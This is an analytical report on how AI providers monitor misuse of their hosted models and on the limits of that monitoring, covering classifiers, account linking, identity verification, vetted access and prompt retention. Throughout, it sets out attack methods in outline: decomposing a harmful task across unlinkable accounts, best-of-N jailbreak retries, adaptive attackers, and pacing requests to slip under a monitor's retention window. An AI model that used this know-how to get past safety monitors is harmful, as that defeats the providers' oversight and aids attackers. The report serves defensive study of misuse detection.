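Microsoft has described in some detail how it monitors abuse of the models it hosts on its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. Classifiers first label harmful content in prompts and outputs by category and severity. A second component scores patterns in a customer's use, such as how often the classifiers flag content, how severe that content is, and whether repeated jailbreak attempts suggest intent. An AI model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and authorised employees examine cases where the model's confidence is too low. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer,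 who can usually explain or correct the problem before losing access.

This design mostly accumulates evidence from single requests, so a task split into pieces that raise no flags would add little to the customer's score. The documents describe patterns within one customer's traffic, not links between customers, and Microsoft separates the data it stores for human review by customer resource. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of storage and human review and warns that detection may then be less accurate, but it doesn't say by how much. Its description also gives no accuracy figures for the standard arrangement.

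OpenAI assesses the risk of cyberattacks at the level of whole campaigns. The threats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include attacks that a user assembles from permissible steps in different sessions, accounts or products. GPT-6 Astra's real-time misuse monitor, however, works at the level of the conversation. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity. A specially trained reasoning model then judges the content the classifier flags and can block the answer.

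Sorting by topic first makes attacks a larger share of the traffic that remains. If 1% of the 10 million sessions in the example concerned cybersecurity and all 100 malicious ones were among them, the ratio of harmless to malicious sessions would fall from about 100,000:1 to about 1,000:1. Brown and colleagues note that their monitor works better when the provider can filter traffic beforehand.

OpenAI's system analyzes requests together mainly at the account level. When an account passes a risk threshold, automated systems, and sometimes staff, examine it more deeply for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. OpenAI can then add monitoring, have the model refuse more of the account's requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. These graduated responses limit the damage from a false flag, since a wrongly suspected researcher may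 lose some answers but not the whole account.

Many businesses build their own products on OpenAI's models, so thousands of people may share one account. A business can attach a "safety identifier" to each request to distinguish its users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI also has a feature called safety context, which combines safety signals from several conversations. The card mentions it in tests on self-harm and violence, where the user's intent may not be clear from any single message.

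The card reports how well the two-stage monitor flagged a set of difficult examples. Some came from real traffic, some came from OpenAI's investigators, and some were synthetic. Such a set is useful for comparing monitors, but not for estimating recall on real misuse. The card also describes enforcement against users but doesn't give an error rate for it.

Anthropic's most informative recent figures come from prompting Claude to assess each conversation immediately after it responds. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently someone should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

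Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so a decomposed attack that both classifiers miss doesn't count as an error. A 1% false positive rate would mean about 100,000 false flags in 10 million sessions, so the assessments are better suited to choosing what to review than to blocking users. They are short and take little compute to produce, so they are convenient to analyze together. Anthropic says that since June the assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods hadn't identified, though it doesn't say how much.

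Other disclosures are narrower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against that technique, but it doesn't show how the classifier would do against undiscovered ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two newer releases as the same underlying model, with Fable open to everyone behind strong safeguards and Mythos available to verified organisations.

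These figures concern single conversations, single summaries or one type of attack. They don't measure what share of campaigns a provider finds by joint analysis, or how often it wrongly links harmless accounts. To be useful, such figures would also need a stated unit, such as a session or an account, because a low error rate per session can mean a much higher one per account. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per session, a harmless account that runs 200 sessions a month has an 18% chance of at least one false flag in that month, if the errors are independent.

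## What cannot be detected when accounts cannot be linked

A provider can add up one attacker's requests only if it knows or correctly guesses which requests are theirs. But attackers can open new accounts, steal other people's or buy access from a reseller. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a study from August 2026, works out what a provider can still detect when it can't link those accounts. It proves that in some cases no analysis of the traffic can distinguish an attack from harmless use.

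### Who sends the requests and who gets the answers

A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider treats as coming from the same user because they share an account or other signals. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers reach the same party, whether or not the provider can tell.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a company account, and Ana also has a private one. Ana sends request 1 from the company account and request 2 from her private account, and Ben sends request 3 from the company account. The provider can link requests 1 and 3, but request 2 forms its own linkable group. If Ana and Ben don't share their answers with anyone, the access coalitions are requests 1 and 2 for Ana and request 3 for Ben. Ana's coalition spans two linkable groups, and the company account's group contains requests from both coalitions.

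Both mismatches occur in practice. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a single account that a reseller used to relay tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In the copying campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, thousands of accounts gathered answers for one company.

### Signals that link accounts

Providers link accounts mainly by payment, network, timing and content. Two accounts that use the same bank card probably have the same owner. Accounts may also share a network address or a proxy service, start and stop at the same times, or send requests built from the same template.

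All these signals can link accounts that belong to different people. Families share cards, thousands of students share a university's network addresses, and many strangers copy the same popular template. But a provider that demands strong evidence before linking accounts will often split one attacker into several apparent users. Safeguards attached to one account, such as the stricter refusals that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes for high-risk users, then don't carry over to a new, unlinked account.

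A provider that links accounts on weak evidence will treat some strangers as the same user, and their unrelated requests may then look like parts of one attack. This is hard to avoid at scale, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly linked only one pair in a billion would create about 500 false links.

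### Two worlds with the same logs

The study's central argument has four premises:

1. A harmful task needs several pieces, say A, B and C. The provider's policy allows each piece, and harmless users request them too.
2. The requests for A, B and C come from three accounts that the provider can't link.
3. The provider can use everything in its logs, including the text, order and timing of all requests, the account details and its own earlier decisions. It has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each answer would enable.
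4. Nothing that happens to the answers after they leave the service appears in the logs.

A single attacker may hold all three accounts and combine the answers, or the accounts may belong to three strangers who never meet. The logs, including the timestamps, can be identical in both cases.

A detection rule is a calculation on the logs, so it makes the same decisions in both worlds, provided any random numbers it draws are also the same. Any rule must therefore either allow all three requests, so that the attack succeeds in the first world, or block at least one, which stops the attack but refuses a harmless person in the second world.

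A better model doesn't help when accounts can't be linked, because it has only the same logs to work from. The same limit prevents it from distinguishing an engineer from an intruder who sends the same five requests. Here the provider has even less information, because it also doesn't know whether the requests belong together.

The proof shows only that identical logs are possible, not that they are common. Real attackers may leave evidence in the logs by reusing a template, keeping the same hours on every account, or requesting pieces that unrelated users rarely request in the same week. The fourth premise can also fail when an agent does the work, because the results of earlier requests may reappear in the logs. This happened when the group that attacked roughly fifty organisations reloaded its saved records.

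### When a defence still works

A provider that can't identify the attacker can still stop the attack by refusing one necessary piece of the task to everyone. Suppose a task needs four pieces and ten harmless users request each one. Refusing all requests for one piece stops the attack but also blocks 10 of the 40 harmless requests, or 25%. If the provider does this in a random half of cases, it stops half of the attacks and refuses 12.5% of the harmless requests on average. The study proves that no rule beats this trade-off when the attacker tries only once and the attacker's requests look the same in the logs as harmless requests for the same pieces.

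The provider can stop the same attacks while refusing far fewer harmless requests if harmless users return in groups it can recognise. For example, if all ten harmless requests for a piece come from one security company that uses the same account every week, the provider can allow that account and refuse newcomers. In the study's data, an ideal rule of this kind stopped all single-attempt attacks while refusing about 0.8% of harmless requests for the same pieces. When every harmless user was also a newcomer, stopping all those attacks meant refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests.

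Retries largely remove this advantage. To stop an attacker who keeps trying, the provider has to refuse every attempt, and harmless newcomers retry as well. Let d be the share of harmless requests that the rule refuses when everyone tries once, β the share that the provider is willing to refuse, and R the number of attempts a person makes before giving up. For small β and d, the lowest achievable success rate is:

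share of attacks that succeed ≈ 1 − β / (R × d)

The rate can't fall below zero. With β = 1% and d = 0.8%, if everyone tries once, the provider can apply the rule every time without exceeding its limit, and no attack succeeds. If everyone tries twice, it can apply the rule only about 63% of the time, so about 37% of attacks succeed. With sixteen attempts per person, about 92% succeed.

Part of this effect depends on what the provider counts. If it counts the people who never get an answer, rather than the requests it refuses, sixteen refusals of the same newcomer count once, and the study's formula no longer depends on R. Retries may therefore be less damaging than these figures suggest for a provider that cares mainly about how many people it shuts out.

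But each retry also shows the attacker what gets through, while the provider never learns whether the person it refused was an attacker. In simulations, attackers who learned from the provider's decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who didn't adapt.

### A test of ten policies

The study tested the theory on 91 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which ran only in a sandbox. Two commercial models refused each task when asked for it directly, but the protected service answered every piece when it was sent alone. The researchers ran the resulting code to check that each piece worked and that the pieces together completed the task.

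For comparison, they generated 11,393 matched harmless requests. Each produced code that passed the same tests as one of the attacker's pieces, but nobody combined the answers into a harmful whole. The test also included ordinary traffic, mostly real chat messages. A policy was acceptable only if it refused at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

The ten policies were a baseline with no defence, eight detectors, and one policy with privileged information about which piece each request supplied. On the tasks set aside for evaluation, the best detector within both caps let 97.6% of attacks succeed. Three others reduced this to between 93.9% and 94.6% but refused 1.3% to 1.4% of the matched requests. The remaining four stopped no attacks.

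When the privileged policy added up the pieces released to all users together, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the matched requests. When it added them up separately for each linkable group, attackers with new accounts got past it every time. A hypothetical detector with information about who combined the answers would have stopped every attack without refusing anyone else. The working detectors could often recognise the pieces, so they mainly lacked information about who would receive the answers.

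The researchers also tested the policies on 11 task families not used to build the defences. When traffic contained many matched requests, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt against every policy that stayed within the caps, and all succeeded by the second.

These figures depend heavily on how many harmless users request the same pieces. With only about one matched harmless request per attack request, one detector held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% by the fifth. Nobody outside the providers knows the real ratio, and the tasks and matched requests were artificial.

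The 1% cap also applies only to the matched requests, which may be a tiny part of all traffic. If 1 in 1,000 harmless requests were of this kind, refusing 22% of them would affect about 0.02% of all harmless requests. A provider might accept that to prevent a very serious attack. But nearly all the refusals would affect people who do security work. The privileged policy also assumes perfect knowledge of what each request supplies, which no provider has.

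### Why clustering did better in another test

These results seem to contradict those of Brown and colleagues, whose monitor grouped similar requests across accounts and caught more than 80% of distributed attacks in some tests. The two studies made quite different assumptions:

| | Brown and colleagues | *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | Sessions from coding agents and web assistants | Ordinary traffic, plus harmless requests for the same pieces the attacker needs |
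| Traces shared by the attack | Pieces of one exercise leave related text in several sessions | Attack and harmless requests swap roles between runs, so wording doesn't reveal the attacker |
| Attacker | Recorded attacks that don't react to refusals | Can retry and use new accounts |
| Success for the defence | Refusing any harmful request | Keeping at least one necessary piece from the attacker |

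Brown and colleagues found that pieces of the same attack resemble each other even when disguised, and that few harmless sessions in their traffic resembled those pieces as closely. The August study deliberately removed that resemblance to see what remained. Both results can be correct, and Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps only when an attack leaves enough repeated, related evidence to cluster.

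A version of their monitor blocked nothing in the August study, but this was a poor test of the design. The judge was a small 2-billion-parameter model that read at most 400 characters of each request. The matched requests opened with shared introductory text, so the judge usually reached its limit before the question. The two-worlds proof is stronger evidence because it applies to any monitor when the proof's premises hold.

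Real campaigns probably fall between the two sets of assumptions. Clustering works well on habits like Alibaba's fixed instruction or the Bangladeshi operator's identical batches. But a provider discovered these campaigns, and a campaign without shared traces would be less likely to appear in any report.

### Model copying in real chat traffic

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a provider could detect a group of accounts that were copying its model when payment and network details didn't link them. It applied joint analysis to WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It used hashed IP addresses (network addresses in scrambled form) as a stand-in for accounts, which merges people who share an address and can split one person who connects from several places.

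Each week, the monitor summarises the topics of each account's messages and compares them with traffic from the previous four weeks. It looks for a group of accounts that have all moved away from ordinary traffic in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group stands out more than the most distinctive groups of past weeks. Khilar set the thresholds in advance from past weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weeks without a campaign.

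After developing the monitor on earlier data, Khilar froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks. In each simulated campaign, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 requests a week, and no account was busier than an ordinary user's. The three main detectors caught plain campaigns, which used questions from a public mathematics dataset, in 86% to 100% of weeks. When ordinary messages made up half of a campaign, one detector still caught it in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up, and the other two caught nothing. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught essentially no campaigns in the earlier data.

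The false alarm rate was about 2%, twice the target. In about a quarter of runs with no campaign, the monitor raised at least one false alarm within 16 weeks. A provider could reasonably send such alarms to an analyst, but they would be a weak basis for automatic bans.

The simulated campaigns were also far more concentrated than real ones would be. The 50 copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector both kept false alarms low and caught most campaigns. The high detection rates therefore show that the evidence exists in a small population, but they don't establish that a large provider could find it.

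Harmless groups can look the same as a campaign. In the 17 later weeks, a simulated customer testing a model on a standard set of mathematics questions from ten accounts set off the three detectors in 87% to 100% of weeks. Khilar gives a general limit for such cases. Suppose that a harmless group which behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and that the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. Then:

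detection rate ≤ α / π

If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can detect the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. The two-worlds argument therefore gives a limit that a provider can estimate by studying how often its harmless customers act together. Khilar didn't simulate a company that forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. That may be the hardest case, since those requests come from real users.

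In these tests, campaigns gained less when they avoided detection. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected and measured how much it improved at mathematics. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from a campaign that was easy to detect. This result comes from one small model and one mathematics test, and a company that forwards real users' requests might avoid detection without losing any of the improvement.

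One test suggests that joint analysis becomes much more useful even when a provider can link only some of a campaign's accounts. When Khilar supplied 30% of the accounts, as if payment or network records had revealed them, the method found 96% to 100% of all the accounts in the campaign. A provider should expect less, because the test used the campaign's known size and thresholds chosen afterwards.

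### Verified identity

A provider can get around the two-worlds argument only with information that isn't in its ordinary logs, or with some way to limit new accounts and repeated attempts. If everyone had to prove who they were, the provider could link all of one person's accounts.

Anthropic already asks some users to prove their identity. *Identity verification on Claude* explains that individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require verification and ban accounts that fail. This avoids checking everyone, but it can link only the accounts that have already attracted attention.

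Identity verification considerably reduces privacy, because it connects a person's legal identity to an account that may hold very personal conversations. Persona, an outside company, stores the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as during an appeal. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on this data or share it for marketing. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users still worried about how the companies might store and use their data. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, the US Government Accountability Office has separately warned about identity data becoming concentrated with vendors.

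Some honest people can't pass the identity check. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards, so someone whose only valid document is on a phone would fail. If 1% of a million honest users had no acceptable document, 10,000 people would lose access to anything that requires the check.

Verification also identifies only the person who opened the account, who may not be the person receiving the answers. Three accomplices with valid passports could each request one piece of a harmful task and combine the results, and the two-worlds argument would still apply to them. The proxy services in Anthropic's September report used false identities and stolen cards, and a reseller could also recruit real people to pass the check.

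A less intrusive option is a privacy-preserving credential, which proves cryptographically that its holder has passed a check without revealing their name. If an issuer gave each person only one, a provider could limit the number of accounts per person without collecting passports. The provider would still have to trust the issuer, and it couldn't stop people from lending or selling their credentials.

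### Vetted access

A vetted-access programme lets approved users make requests that the provider refuses from everyone else. This changes the first premise of the proof, because a new account can no longer get the pieces without approval. It also gathers harmless specialists into recognisable groups. Under that condition, the ideal rule in the August study refused 0.8% of harmless requests instead of 17.5%.

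Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals who qualify. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as part of its Daybreak security project. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes how it was divided into Blue and Red tiers in August. Daybreak now also offers a specialised model, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, that the company trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

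OpenAI reviews an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider security field, and doesn't approve everyone. Paying more doesn't guarantee approval. An independent researcher with no employer or published work may therefore find it hardest to qualify, even if the research is valuable. Approved customers may use the access only for internal work, so a small company can't use it to build a security product for its clients.

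Applicants give up some privacy too. They may have to describe their security work to the provider, and approval doesn't include zero data retention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models for customers whose traffic it can't inspect. A security team that has promised to keep client data confidential may be unable to use those models without breaking that promise.

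Once access depends on identity, governments can influence who gets it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, and said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Defenders outside the United States also need to protect their systems, and a rule based on nationality excludes them whatever their record.

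Vetting is most useful where few people have a legitimate need for an answer and misuse would be very serious. Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably infer intent from highly technical research. The argument is much weaker for ordinary programming help, which millions of people need but which can form part of an attack. Vetted accounts are also attractive to thieves, so the provider still has to monitor them.

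### Costs for new accounts

A provider can let users stay anonymous but charge more for each new account. If each account cost $20, the best-of-N attacker who needed about 35 accounts for an even chance of success would pay $700, while an honest user would pay $20 once. The same charge on the nearly 5,000 accounts in one of Alibaba's pools would total about $100,000, which a large company can easily afford. An attacker using stolen cards would pass the charge on to the cards' owners.

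Even a small charge would shut out people who have little money or no bank card, and it would end free trials. Providers can use restrictions other than a charge, such as a waiting period or fewer features for new accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts, including those of honest developers, from editing the parts of a conversation that precede Claude's reasoning, because copiers used such edits to extract that reasoning.

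Limits on retries address the other weakness in the August study. If each person could make only two attempts at a sensitive request instead of sixteen, the success rate in the earlier calculation would fall from 92% to 37%. But a limit works only if the provider can tell that two attempts come from the same person, or if a new account costs more than another attempt is worth. Otherwise the attacker continues from another account. Anthropic had already observed in February that proxy networks replaced each banned account with a new one.

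### Sharing between providers

Sharing information helps when an attacker divides work among several companies' models. For example, the studio behind the fake dating apps also used other companies' models for suggested replies and images, and Anthropic gave those companies the relevant details.

How much privacy customers lose depends on what the providers share. A list of proxy addresses reveals little about most customers, although attackers can change addresses quickly. Sharing names, payment details or the text of requests would link accounts more reliably, but it would also give customers' information to companies they never chose to deal with.

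Sharing flags between providers also spreads mistakes. Suppose four providers serve the same honest users, each independently flags 0.1% of them by mistake, and each bans anyone flagged by any of the four. About 0.4% of those users would lose access to all four services. Providers could reduce this harm by treating an outside flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and by telling users where the flag came from so that they can appeal.

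If an attacker gets some of the pieces from an open-weight model running on their own computer, no company has a record of those requests, so an agreement between providers to share records would not cover them.

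## Whether detection requires keeping prompts and outputs

Even if a provider can link an attacker's requests, it can't analyse them together unless it keeps some record of the earlier ones. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, it doesn't keep the prompts or outputs. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and announced that it would keep all traffic on these "Mythos-class" models for 30 days, including traffic from customers with ZDR agreements.

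### The 30-day rule

Anthropic had been considering the question since at least February. *Previous goals*, an archive of its public safety roadmap, includes the company's statement that zero data retention (ZDR) for every customer would "greatly hamper" efforts to detect misuse. Staff finished a report on the subject on 29 March, but it was internal, so outsiders can't check how strong its evidence was. On 5 May Anthropic announced a major project to change retention for some future models.

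The rule applies to the Fable and Mythos models, and to any later ones that Anthropic designates, on every platform, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models by November. Individuals and most business customers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. Organisations with ZDR could keep ZDR for older Claude models, but had to turn on retention wherever they wanted to use the covered models.

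Anthropic's main reason for keeping prompts and outputs was that best-of-N jailbreaking, espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. At the launch it also said the data would help it identify and reduce false positives, and promised not to train models on the data. Its August risk report added another reason. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts or API keys against the customers they belonged to, and had caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. In such cases the zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer is the victim.

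Under the original terms in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, only a small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation, and only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Their tools prevented copying and export, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required keeping it.

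The October wording was looser. It gave a flag for potential harm as one example of when review could occur, and no longer mentioned the block on copying. An automated flag was also enough for Anthropic to keep data beyond 30 days. Anthropic describes such cases as rare, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, flags would extend retention for 10,000 of every 10 million harmless sessions. The November terms again refer to a safety investigation, but they describe 30 days as a minimum. These changes may only be differences in drafting, since Anthropic didn't announce a change in practice with them.

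In its risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that requiring data logs would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It added that the rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

Customers objected, particularly in regulated industries, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their difficulties. A business that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify all its clients and amend their contracts. Many businesses also have rules about who may read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and want their own cleared staff to review any flags. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also mentions the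 GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

In September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the return of ZDR and lower prices the "big win for customers".

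### Five premises

The case for the original rule depends on five claims:

1. Some serious misuse shows only when someone examines many requests together.
2. Detecting it requires some memory of earlier requests.
3. That memory must contain the text of prompts and outputs, not only scores, fingerprints or embeddings.
4. It must go back about a month.
5. The provider must hold it.

The full conclusion follows only if all five are true. If the text requirement alone failed, for example, a provider could still justify keeping scores for a month.

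The published campaigns are good evidence that some model copying shows only across many prompts, but the evidence is less clear for intrusions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across multiple interactions, even though the company was offering customers zero data retention (ZDR). Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

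### How little memory can be enough

A classifier that detects misuse across requests must, almost by definition, keep some record of earlier requests, but that record can be very small. A running total of suspicion scores takes one number per account, so totals for 10 million accounts would fit in about 80 megabytes.

Detection can also work with a trace that is kept only briefly. The espionage campaign against thirty targets peaked at several operations per second, so a buffer cleared every five minutes would have held hundreds of its requests at once. Sometimes the attackers supply the record of earlier activity themselves, as the group that targeted roughly fifty organisations did with its saved victim lists.

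Anthropic's ZDR agreements already allowed it to keep the results of its safety classifiers, which it says it does to enforce its usage policy. It could therefore count an account's flags without keeping any text. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in August that its existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluated each interaction individually. For Anthropic's customers, the change in June was the retention of text, so the case for the rule depends heavily on what text adds to the records the company could already keep.

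### Text compared with derived records

A derived record is anything a provider computes from a request and keeps after deleting the text. The table compares four kinds of derived record with the text itself.

| Record | Misuse it can help detect | Re-analysis when a new attack becomes known | Clearing a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score or category | Repeated flags, weak evidence that adds up | Only for what the old classifier measured | Almost impossible without asking the customer |
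| Fingerprint | Near-identical prompts | Can find copies of a known prompt | Shows repetition, but not its purpose |
| Embedding | Reworded prompts and related subjects | A new classifier can run on it, with some loss of detail | Shows the general subject |
| Summary | Tasks split into pieces | Works if the summary includes the relevant detail | Often possible |
| Full text | All of these | Fully possible | Possible unless the answer lies outside the traffic |

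Records derived from prompts can be enough to flag best-of-N jailbreaking, because embeddings or fingerprints reveal the repetition and classifier scores reveal that the prompt is suspicious. Chen and colleagues detected the equivalent attack on image classifiers with embeddings alone. Detecting stolen keys may not require text either, since a sudden change in request volume, hours of use or network address can suggest that someone else is using the account.

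Decomposition is much harder to detect without the prompts and outputs, because the pieces may all have low scores. Embeddings can help find related pieces, but in the system Liao and colleagues built, a language model still had to read the pieces.

A provider needn't keep every prompt and output. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built stores an average embedding for each cluster and the text of only the more suspicious requests. If those requests made up 1% of traffic, a month of stored text would equal about seven hours of full retention. But the stored text may lack an essential piece of the misuse if that piece scored low for suspicion.

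Summaries are probably the strongest alternative to full text, and Anthropic's method for reviewing computer use already relies on them. A provider could write the summary while processing the request and then delete the text. But a good summary of a confidential merger plan is also confidential, so a provider that kept the summary would comply with the wording of a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement while defeating much of its purpose.

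### Re-analysis and mistaken flags

Keeping text has a clearer advantage when a provider discovers that its earlier screening was wrong. For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rate answers from Anthropic's models exchanged roughly 133 million messages with models whose blocking classifiers for biology were off. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so a provider that kept only classifier results would have had nothing to check.

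Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could later run a newer model over them as a classifier. This flagged 62 transcripts that weren't from red-teaming, ai.rud.is reports, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Because of the gap, the company still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

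These were contractors' chats, not customers' confidential traffic, but the same kind of failure could occur in either. Derived records contain the mistakes of the system that made them. A new classifier run on embeddings from a separate system could have provided a partial check. But it would probably have missed details in long transcripts, and nobody could have read the flagged transcripts to check its results.

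Keeping the text also helps customers who are flagged by mistake. Suppose a bank's security team gets high misuse scores in a dozen sessions. A reviewer with only the scores must trust the classifier or ask the bank, while a reviewer with the text can often see that the team is working on the bank's own test system. A record that reveals less therefore gives most customers more privacy, but a wrongly flagged customer may have more to explain. The reviewer could also be software. Anthropic aims to build a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human involvement.

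These cases show that stored text is very useful for re-analysis and review, and often useful for detecting decomposition, but they don't show that every alarm requires it. Anthropic argued in September that it isn't enough to analyse each interaction separately and "then instantaneously discard the data". This is a good argument against keeping nothing, but a provider could also discard the text and keep a derived record, such as a summary or an embedding. Anthropic could test whether the text is needed by running the same detector on stored text and on derived records, at the same false positive rate, and publishing how many campaigns each version found.

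### How much text an embedding contains

An embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text, can be almost as revealing as the text itself. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). They trained a model to reconstruct the original text by comparing the embedding of each attempt with the stored one and repeatedly correcting the attempt. It exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages. It also recovered people's full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

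Recovering a short passage from its embedding is less surprising given the embedding's size. An embedding of 1,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16,000 bits, while a 32-token passage is only about 130 characters, or roughly 1,000 bits of plain text. A session of 50,000 words would need about 300,000 bits even with very strong compression, so a single embedding can't contain all of it. Recovery is therefore a serious concern for short prompts, and for long documents that a provider embeds in small sections.

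Fingerprints made with one-way hashes are safer, but someone who has them can still guess a text and check whether its fingerprint matches. This works well for predictable prompts, such as a known template with an unknown customer's name. The average of a large cluster of embeddings reveals much less about any one request, but it is also less useful for investigating that request.

### Why 30 days

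The launch post, the policy page and the September announcement give no reason for choosing 30 days instead of seven or ninety. Anthropic refers only to storing data for "a meaningful period of time". The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who wrote in August that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour". This supports keeping data for a week at least as well as for a month.

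Anthropic most likely chose 30 days because it already used that period elsewhere. Its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* refers to other organisations that "already retain data for 30 days", so extending the same period to ZDR customers would have required few new systems. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the figure also matches a White House executive order, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the order concerns sharing models with the government before release, not storing customers' prompts.

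Known campaigns lasted from three hours, for an intrusion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, to nine months, for the Chinese campaign against Vietnamese systems. That is too wide a range to suggest one natural window. A 30-day window would cover the whole intrusion but only about a ninth of the Chinese campaign.

A monitor doesn't need the whole campaign, though. It needs enough related requests in the window at the same time. Suppose that it raises an alarm at k related requests within W days, and that a task takes n requests. An attacker who avoids the alarm can send at most k − 1 of them in any W days, so the task takes at least:

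minimum time = (⌈n / (k − 1)⌉ − 1) × W

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean that the number inside is rounded up. With k = 8, a decomposed task of 40 requests and a best-of-N attack of 700 would take at least this long:

| Retention window | 40 requests | 700 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 days | 99 days |
| 7 days | 35 days | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 150 days | 8.1 years |
| 90 days | 450 days | 24 years |

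Keeping data for even a week would seriously hinder the 700-request attack. Keeping it for a month instead of a week matters more for the 40-request task, because a patient spy may tolerate a task that takes 35 days but not one that takes 150. A task of seven requests never triggers the alarm, however long the provider keeps the data. These figures assume that the provider groups the requests correctly, which is much harder for decomposition than for best-of-N.

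A longer window also has drawbacks. Keeping text for 90 days instead of 30 triples the amount that a thief could steal in one breach. It also triples the number of requests to compare, so the number of possible pairs grows about ninefold, and more harmless requests will resemble one another by chance. Brown and colleagues' monitor lost part of its advantage when harmless traffic grew tenfold. A provider that raised k to avoid extra false alarms would lose some of the time gain shown in the table.

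The better argument for keeping text for a month is that investigators need it after an alarm. Suppose a provider notices a campaign on its 25th day. With a seven-day window, the provider has already deleted the first 18 days of text and may never identify the earliest victims. With a 30-day window, it still has all the text and can preserve the relevant parts while it investigates. Anthropic needed ten days to investigate the thirty-target campaign, so a short window would keep deleting evidence during the investigation unless the provider made an exception to preserve it.

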